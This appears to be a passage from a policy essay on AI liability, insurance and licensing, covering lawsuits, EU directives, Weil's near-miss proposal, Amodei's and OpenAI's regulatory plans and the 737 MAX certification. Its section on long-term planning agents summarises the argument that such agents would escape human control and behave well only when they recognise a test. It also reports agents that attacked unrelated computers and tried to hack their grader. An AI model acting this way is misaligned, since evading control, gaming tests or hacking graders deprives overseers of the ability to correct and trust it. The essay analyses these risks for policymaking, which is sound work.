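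On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify AI developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue those developers. Third-party suits matter because many of the people an AI agent could hurt never agreed to use it. A person whose bank account an agent empties has no contract with the agent's developer, and may struggle to show that the developer owed them a duty of care.

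### The two European directives

The European Union planned two liability laws but dropped one of them, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people who sue for negligence and similar faults. The directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, in certain cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims, including many over discrimination or purely financial loss.

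The new Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when the software runs on the developer's own servers, which resolves for the EU the question that OpenAI and the families dispute in California. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

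A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court also presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

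The last presumption could matter most for AI. It applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, for instance because nobody can trace how a neural network reached its answer. If the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on scientific knowledge rather than the company's own knowledge, so a developer cannot qualify for it by failing to look for defects.

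The presumption about safety rules links liability to assurance, because a developer that skips a mandatory check makes it easier for the other side to prove its case. Whether passing a check should help the developer is more contested.

### Proving what caused the harm

These presumptions would help parents like the Raines much more than the victims of a biological attack, who would first have to find out that the attacker had used a particular model. Even when the model is known, its answers often lead to injury only through a person's decision to act. In one case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

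Supporters of liability answer that the law doesn't generally require the defendant to be the only cause, and that courts in California ask whether its conduct was a substantial factor. Chatbots also leave unusually good evidence, since few injured people get a written transcript of what the product did. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to hand over his chat logs within days. This advantage disappears for a model with published weights, because users can run it on their own machines and keep no logs.

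If victims know that an AI model helped an attacker but can't identify which one, courts could divide the damages among developers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken, recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula. Extending this rule to AI would be difficult because models differ. An attacker would presumably choose the model with the weakest safeguards, but a rule based on market share would make the developer with the most customers pay the most.

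### Harm spread over many people

Suppose a faulty billing agent overcharges a million people by $50 each. The total harm is $50 million, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action lets one case cover everyone, although companies often block it with contracts that force customers into private arbitration. According to a Future of Life Institute (2026) summary, the institute's model bill would allow class actions, ban forced arbitration and let victims sue for up to six years after they discover an injury.

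State attorneys general can also sue on the public's behalf. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and complaints that shared long passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those against Meta, which had reached a large settlement with states in August. Such suits can punish harm that is spread across many people, but they depend on elected officials who choose whom to sue.

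Institutions that bear the indirect costs have had less success. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports. If other courts treat claims against AI developers the same way, a developer could harm many pupils and owe nothing to the schools that cope with the results.

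### Harm that cannot wait for a verdict

Garcia settled fifteen months after the complaint, without a verdict, and several generations of models came out in that time. A critic of liability can fairly ask how such a slow process could govern the technology.

Supporters reply that liability is supposed to work through expectation, so a developer should act when it foresees a suit. Some evidence supports this. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In October 2025, with several suits pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both announcements came after children had died, and they can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone because both companies were also under pressure from legislators and the press.

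Courts can act sooner when a claimant asks for an order instead of money. In the stalking case, OpenAI suspended the man's account in April 2026, a day before the woman sued, and the judge ordered that the account stay blocked. The woman's lawyer said getting the order took less than one business day. The order protected one person from one identifiable user, which is the kind of danger that judges handle well.

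A suit filed on 12 November 2026 asks for a much larger order, one blocking further development of the most advanced AI models. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If the suit succeeded, a judge would be forbidding an activity before the feared harm occurred. That would give up the main attraction of liability, which is that no official has to decide in advance what is safe enough.

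### A firm that cannot pay

The hardest objection to liability is that a firm cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets. If a deployment has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected loss to society is $1 billion (0.01 × $100 billion). But a firm with $10 billion in assets expects to pay at most $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion).

Now suppose that extra safety work would cost $300 million and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. It would spare the public $800 million in expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But it would save the firm only $80 million, so a firm that cares only about money would skip it. In his Noema essay, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

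The incentive is weaker still if the firm might escape suit. If it would be held liable only half the time, it expects to pay $50 million, and the safety work saves it $40 million. The usual remedy is to raise damages to *h/q*, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the chance of being held liable, but this works only if the firm's assets cover that sum. This firm has $10 billion, so the remedy works only for harms up to $5 billion.

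Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be liable in place of an insolvent developer. This gives businesses a reason to check their suppliers' finances, but a hospital or a bank couldn't pay $100 billion in damages either.

Compulsory insurance increases the money available to pay damages. Suppose the law requires the firm to buy $40 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $400 million without the safety work and $80 million with it. The work now saves the firm $320 million in premiums and $80 million in its own expected losses. This total of $400 million exceeds the work's $300 million cost, so the firm does the work. The result depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the firm has done the work and how much it helps. If the firm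 and its insurer would avoid being sued half the time, the saving falls to $200 million and the firm again does nothing. Doubling the award doesn't help, because the harm already exceeds the firm's assets and insurance combined.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil observes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes collecting some of the money before a catastrophe, through punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases where the developer can still pay. These cases are near misses, incidents that did limited harm but came from a fault that might have caused a disaster. For example, an AI agent asked to cut costs might break into a supplier's computers and do $20 million of damage. That damage is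 modest, but the same disregard for limits might have shut down a power grid.

In the running example, the firm's assets cannot cover $90 billion of the possible harm, an expected shortfall of $900 million. Suppose the same fault has a 30% chance of causing a near miss first. If a court adds $3 billion to the damages for a near miss, the firm expects to pay an extra 0.3 × $3 billion, or $900 million, which equals that shortfall. If the safety work cuts near misses in the same proportion as disasters, from 30% to 6%, it saves the firm an expected $720 million on near misses and $80 million on the disaster. The total is $800 million, which is what the work is worth to the public.

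The table compares these cases. It leaves out ordinary compensation for near misses and treats the near miss and the disaster as separate possibilities.

| Situation | Firm's expected cost | Saving from the $300 million of safety work | Does it pay the firm to do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $100 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | Yes |
| Has $10 billion | $100 million | $80 million | No |
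| Has $10 billion and escapes suit half the time | $50 million | $40 million | No |
| Has $10 billion and $40 billion of insurance | $500 million | $400 million | Yes |
| Same insurance, but escapes suit half the time | $250 million | $200 million | No |
| Has $10 billion; pays $3 billion for a near miss that is 30% likely | $1 billion | $800 million | Yes |
| Has $10 billion; pays all of it for a near miss that is 1% likely | $200 million | $160 million | No |

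The last row shows where the method fails. The rarer the near miss, the larger the award has to be, and the award can't exceed what the firm owns. Here the near miss must be at least 9% likely for the firm to face the full incentive. Weil concedes in comments at GreaterWrong that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller and more likely ones, and that it isn't clear any politically viable policy would do much about the rest. A model that hides its intentions until it can no longer be stopped would be such a case, and a model that gives a single patient attacker what he needs might be another.

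Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster. In the example, a $50 million filter that stopped every near miss but left the underlying fault in place would save the firm $900 million while barely benefiting the public. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would tie the award to an elasticity, meaning how much the risk of disaster falls when a developer takes the cheapest steps to prevent the smaller harm. If those steps would not have reduced the risk of disaster, the developer would owe no punitive damages.

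This is sensible, but it requires courts to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and how much a precaution nobody took would have reduced it. Liability was meant to spare officials this kind of guesswork, which was also the weakest part of the safety case for biological weapons. Courts would at least have a real incident to study, and they could learn from one case to the next.

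American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, while Weil's version would apply to careful developers too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 150 times. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

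### What insurers will cover

By February 2026, insurance was an established part of Weil's plan. The notice for a talk he gave that month (Harvard College, 2026) describes a requirement for developers to buy cover in amounts that rise with their models' potentially dangerous capabilities. A model that can help with virology would need more cover than one that can only summarise emails. The developer would therefore pay for a dangerous capability before release, and the insurer would have reason to examine the model because its own money would be at stake.

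Insurers may not want this business. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses at companies relying on the same faulty model. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

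Other insurers have started to cover AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies suit failures that can be defined and measured, such as accuracy falling below an agreed level. Insurers that offer them need much the same evidence as a regulator would.

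Frontier developers can get only small amounts of insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though some of its sources gave a lower figure. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the $40 billion in the example. If a government required $40 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. If only one or two insurers would sell it, they would decide which models the public could have.

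The nuclear industry shows one way to extend private insurance. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator buys as much insurance as the market will provide, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, which would also give each of them a reason to monitor the others. If damages exceed the limit, the Act leaves Congress to decide who pays. The government has never relied on the fund alone, and also requires every reactor operator to hold a licence.

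## The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that liability is not enough for the worst harms AI could cause, because compensation cannot undo them. A company can repay someone whose bank account its AI agent emptied, but no payment can bring back a million people killed in an epidemic. For the same reason, few people would let a company run a nuclear reactor just because it is insured against a meltdown.

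Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972) gave this idea a legal form in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Some rules, like liability, let a person take what belongs to someone else and pay for it afterwards, while others require the owner's consent first. When payment can't compensate for the loss, people need a right to refuse. A developer can't ask everyone an epidemic might reach for consent, so a public authority has to consent or refuse on their behalf.

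The developer is badly placed to make this decision, because it collects the profit from a release and bears only part of the danger. The risk also grows with the number of competing developers. Suppose five companies are about to reach the same dangerous capability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If a single authority that was no better at judging safety decided for all five, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%. In practice the gap is smaller, since companies that use similar tests tend to make similar mistakes. Excess caution also does more harm when it comes from a single authority, because a wrong refusal keeps the capability from everybody.

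### Developers, training runs and releases

A licence can cover the developer, a training run or a release, and the authority would have different evidence in each case.

Before licensing a developer, the authority decides whether the company is fit to do this work at all, much as a bank needs a charter before it takes deposits. The authority examines the company's practices, such as how it guards its model weights and investigates incidents. Like any check on how a developer works, this review covers theft and misuse inside the company but provides only indirect evidence that a particular model is safe.

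A licence for a training run applies before the model exists, usually when the run will use more than a set amount of computation. Only this licence can stop a dangerous system from being built. But the authority has no model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on the developer's plans, and developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. The licence would also not cover improvements to an existing model that don't need a large run.

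A release licence rests on the best evidence because the authority can examine the finished product, including its filters and monitoring. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the authority can also withdraw permission later. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal achieves little because other people already have copies, so the authority has only one chance to get the decision right.

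### From 2023 to 2026

The AI industry brought licensing into the American debate. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why frontier models might need such treatment: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities soon spread to other developers. The paper recommended safety standards, duties to keep regulators informed, and some means of enforcement. It presented licensing as one enforcement option, at release and perhaps during development, but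 only for the riskiest activities.

Altman had testified before a subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. In September 2023 the two senators published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would keep their licences only if they managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents. Injured people would also be able to sue, so licensing would not replace liability.

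The idea returned in a different form in June 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Amodei thought that the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since settled whether the risks were real.

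Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November. The essay calls for power to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases, as quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Companies would also assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. A further proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

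OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. The two companies also disagree about state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas OpenAI wants federal law to override state rules on the same dangers. The table compares the proposals.

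| Provision | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of computation | The most capable, once CAISI has the staff and equipment |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, self-improvement |
| Who tests before release | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises | CAISI |
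| Power over release | Government can block or reverse it | None; the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Power over training and internal use | Government can block both (added in November) | None; outside assessors report on internal use |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days (added in November) | None |
| State laws on the same dangers | States may mostly go further | Federal law replaces them |
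| Effect of compliance on lawsuits | No protection | No blanket protection |

Even Amodei's version is not quite a licence, because it doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for approval. In one passage of the June essay, the government may block a model if it determines, in light of an outside assessment, that the risk is unacceptable. This is a veto, so the developer could release the model if the government made no decision. Another passage would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of showing safety back on the developer. Legislators would have to choose between these wordings, and the choice matters most when the evidence is unclear.

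OpenAI's blueprint is explicit that if CAISI misses its deadline because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the rule therefore constrains developers least when the evaluator is busiest. Khan would replace automatic permission with a limited extension, or fund CAISI well enough to keep up.

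President Trump's executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued the same week as the blueprint, falls short of what either company asked for. It sets up a voluntary review of frontier models and rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI called it an important step forward, three years after its chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Its position may be shifting again. On 2 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI summarised OpenAI's leaders as saying that laboratories should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems.

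### Where Congress stands

Congress has passed no law that requires permission to train or release a frontier model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse.

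The proposals that drew more attention in 2026 rely on disclosure and audits. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, members of both parties introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

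Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One public affairs professor Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, but another thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. A licensing law would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as what it passes. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws in a single vote, while CAISI would need years to develop ways to measure self-improvement or loss of control. If Congress cancelled those laws first, the duties California now imposes would lapse before a working replacement existed.

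### Agents that nobody can safely test

All these proposals assume that testers can find out whether a model is dangerous. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that testers can't do this for one kind of system. Two of its authors, Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation* the year before.

The article is about long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Developers can produce such agents through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Suppose an agent is capable enough to work out where its reward comes from. People could withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so it can expect to collect more if it first prevents them from doing either. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable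 agent of this kind would have a reason to escape human control, whatever task its developers intended.

To test an agent's tendency to escape, testers could give it a real opportunity, which would be reckless, or a fake one, which a capable agent might recognise. It might then behave well until it had a real opportunity. A failed test would still be informative, but if the agent passed, the testers couldn't tell whether it was safe or had recognised the test.

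Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to refuse to permit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Because tests can't identify which agents are too capable, the limit has to be based on the resources used to build them. Regulators would list the abilities they consider dangerous, estimate the computation and other resources needed to produce an agent that has them, and forbid developers to build long-term planning agents with that much or more. Developers would have to report the resources they used.

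There is some evidence for the behaviour that worries Cohen and colleagues. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. The attempt to hack the grader is close to what Cohen and colleagues predicted. The damage was small and people found out about the attacks, so the agents were not yet too capable to catch.

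Amodei draws a more hopeful lesson from such cases, arguing that today's models misbehave often enough for researchers to learn what causes it and how to prevent it. This depends on how well findings from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they carry over, research on other models can add to the evidence from testing a particular model. Evidence from inside a model, such as signs that it recognises a test, might also break the deadlock, because Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns what testers can learn from behaviour. Their argument also assumes that training produces an agent that pursues reward above all else, but a trained model may have other aims or no stable aims.

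The proposal would cost much more to adopt now than in 2024, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models for long tasks, and customers pay for this ability. A ban that seemed to concern future systems could cover the next version of a popular product, depending on where regulators drew the line.

### Deciding without evidence

A licensing authority has to decide every application, even when the evidence is inconclusive. It therefore needs either sound evidence or a rule for deciding without it.

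Suppose, for illustration, that a release would bring the public $20 billion in benefits over a year but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The release is worth the risk if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, which is $20 billion divided by $10 trillion. The authority should approve the release if tests show that the chance is under 0.01%, and refuse it if they show that the chance is over 1%. If the tests show only that the chance is below 1%, it could still be above or below 0.2%, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

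Cohen and colleagues would have the authority refuse in such a case, at least for the agents they discuss. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead. Khan's extension of time is a middle option, and its value depends on whether more testing would help. In the example, a three-month delay would cost the public $5 billion. If the extra tests had an even chance of catching a fault that carried a 0.2% risk of the disaster, they would prevent 0.5 × 0.002 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, of expected harm, so the delay would be worthwhile. If Cohen and colleagues are right that no test could catch the fault, the delay would prevent no harm, and the authority would still have to choose between refusing and accepting the risk.

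The weakness of a rule that refuses licenses by default is that someone must decide how much doubt justifies refusal. An authority that demanded proof of safety would refuse every application. A licensing law that sets no limit on acceptable risk leaves that political choice to the official who signs the permit.

### What happened with the 737 MAX

Amodei chose the FAA as a model because aircraft, like AI, are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed. Modern airliners are very safe, partly because of licensing. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of them crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

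The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to do it all. For the 737 MAX, it delegated a large share of this work to Boeing, eventually including much of the assessment of MCAS. The aircraft was also legally a new version of a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed.

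Boeing then changed MCAS, which had been designed to act only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that other parts of the FAA had received information about MCAS, but in fragments, so nobody there could see what the whole system did.

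The FAA also hesitated to use its power to withdraw permission. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

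The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detected a problem, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their systems. Under the act, the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer whose managers interfere with those employees. The act also restricts what the FAA may delegate when a critical design feature is new. Failures still occurred after these changes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA responded by limiting how many of the aircraft Boeing could build.

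An AI licence would run into the same problems. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs re-evaluation, but, as with the 2016 change to MCAS, the developer will usually be the first to know that it has crossed one. The authority would also depend on the developer's staff for knowledge, and on outside testers whom it would have to approve and supervise. Khan suggests that government employees could do the testing themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers.

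The FAA's job was easier in one respect than an AI licensing authority's would be. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, using standards that engineers had refined through decades of accident investigations. An AI authority would have weeks or months and few settled standards. It also couldn't plan to improve those standards by investigating the first disaster if the kind it exists to prevent is severe enough.

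### Capture and newcomers

Economists have warned since at least the 1970s that regulated industries tend to take over their regulators and use them against competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, makes this charge against AI companies. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he had portrayed alarm about AI as a manoeuvre by the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

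A company that slows down alone loses ground and leaves the danger in place, because its rivals carry on. Amodei has said that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's conduct fits this reasoning. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next. Anthropic also wants a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. A leading company that wanted to hold others back could act the same way, so this conduct can't establish Anthropic's motive.

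People who favour regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to claim that no regulation is necessary, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. They object to companies writing the rules, and an independent licensing authority could in principle prevent that.

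In practice, companies may influence the regulator through technical details. Khan observes that whoever defines the measure of self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, and under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop that measure with the developers' help. A good evaluator would also have to hire people from the companies it evaluates. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, keep the final say over their content and have outsiders validate them, and that former company staff take no part in decisions about their old employers. These precautions are ordinary in other regulated industries, and they reduce regulatory capture but don't eliminate it.

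A licence can protect established companies even if nobody intends it to. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. Amodei's proposal avoids most of this problem by covering only models above a threshold of computation, which small companies don't reach. Responding to a similar promise from OpenAI, Khan argues that the requirements still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the frontier. The government could pay for the review, which would cost little with so few applicants. Companies would still have to pay for the safety work, but a company that can't afford to make a dangerous model safe has a weak claim to release it.

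### Delay

Amodei's own essay contains one of the best arguments against slow permits. New medicines typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and Amodei fears that a surge of drugs discovered with AI will overwhelm agencies that assume most candidates don't work. Patients die while they wait for a good drug, and few of their families learn that the approval came too late. A licensing authority that delayed a useful AI model would cause the same kind of harm, and it would be hard to count.

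Supporters reply that an AI review can be much shorter, since testers don't have to follow patients for years, and that delaying frontier AI has benefits because it gives safety researchers more time. Even short delays are a serious setback for a developer. Lotz reports that Amodei described Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks as "very substantial", given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A licence that delayed all of them equally would do each one less harm, because none would fall behind the others.

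That reply doesn't cover Chinese developers, who would not need an American licence to train their models. In response to this problem, Amodei, whom Stanton quotes, proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on selling chips to China, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better protection of model weights. The case for a long licensing process in the United States therefore depends partly on whether those controls work.

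### Political abuse

A government that can refuse a licence can also use the threat of refusal to pressure a company, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will take that threat seriously. In September 2025, for example, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that stations carrying his programme could face consequences for their licences. ABC suspended the programme that evening and brought it back within a week. The commission had not opened a case or revoked a licence. Chatbots answer questions about politics for hundreds of millions of people, so an official who controlled their release would have more leverage than Carr did.

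Amodei anticipates the danger. The June essay proposes limiting the blocking power to four risks and adding protections against favouritism, and the November essay proposes a well-defined administrative process in place of secret judgements. A court could then overturn a refusal that had nothing to do with biological weapons or another of the four risks. It would also help if one body tested the model and published its findings and another decided whether to block it, because an official who wanted to punish a company would have to contradict the public results.

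These protections work best against formal refusals. American law already forbade the Federal Communications Commission to censor programmes, but Carr's remarks had their effect without any decision for a court to review. A developer waiting for a permit would be just as reluctant to sue the authority it needed to please, particularly if a month's delay could let a competitor overtake it. Khan grants that OpenAI's design has an advantage here, since no single official can keep a company from reaching its customers. However, the design therefore lacks the power to stop a release that the evaluator believes could kill a great many people.

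## What testing can establish

Assurance and licensing both require someone to find out, before release, whether a system has the properties that matter. Liability doesn't, so the case for it is stronger where testing can't show this. How much testing can show depends mainly on the property and on how rare failures have to be.

### Four ways to test a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred questions about virology. Benchmarks mostly measure capability, although developers also use them to measure tendencies, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. They are easy to repeat and good for comparing versions of a model. They are weaker evidence of danger, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be little help in a laboratory.

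Red-teaming is the main source of evidence about safeguards. It indicates what someone with the same skill, time and tools as the testers could achieve. Because testers pick the hardest cases, their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others with only the internet, then compare the results. In the safety case for biological weapons, this is the way to estimate *s₁ − s₀*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success. OpenAI ran such a trial in January 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, who did written tasks about creating a biological threat. The participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%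 takes about 200 people in each group, and detecting the rise in the earlier invented example, from 0.1% to 0.2%, would take about 23,000 in each.

After release, a developer can monitor real use through complaints, incident reports and filters that flag conversations. Monitoring is the only method that covers actual operating conditions, so it gives the best evidence about a model's tendencies and about how safeguards hold up under attack. It also gives evidence about the developer's practices, since an inspector can see how quickly the company dealt with a problem. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, and it barely covers models with published weights.

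### How many clean tests are enough

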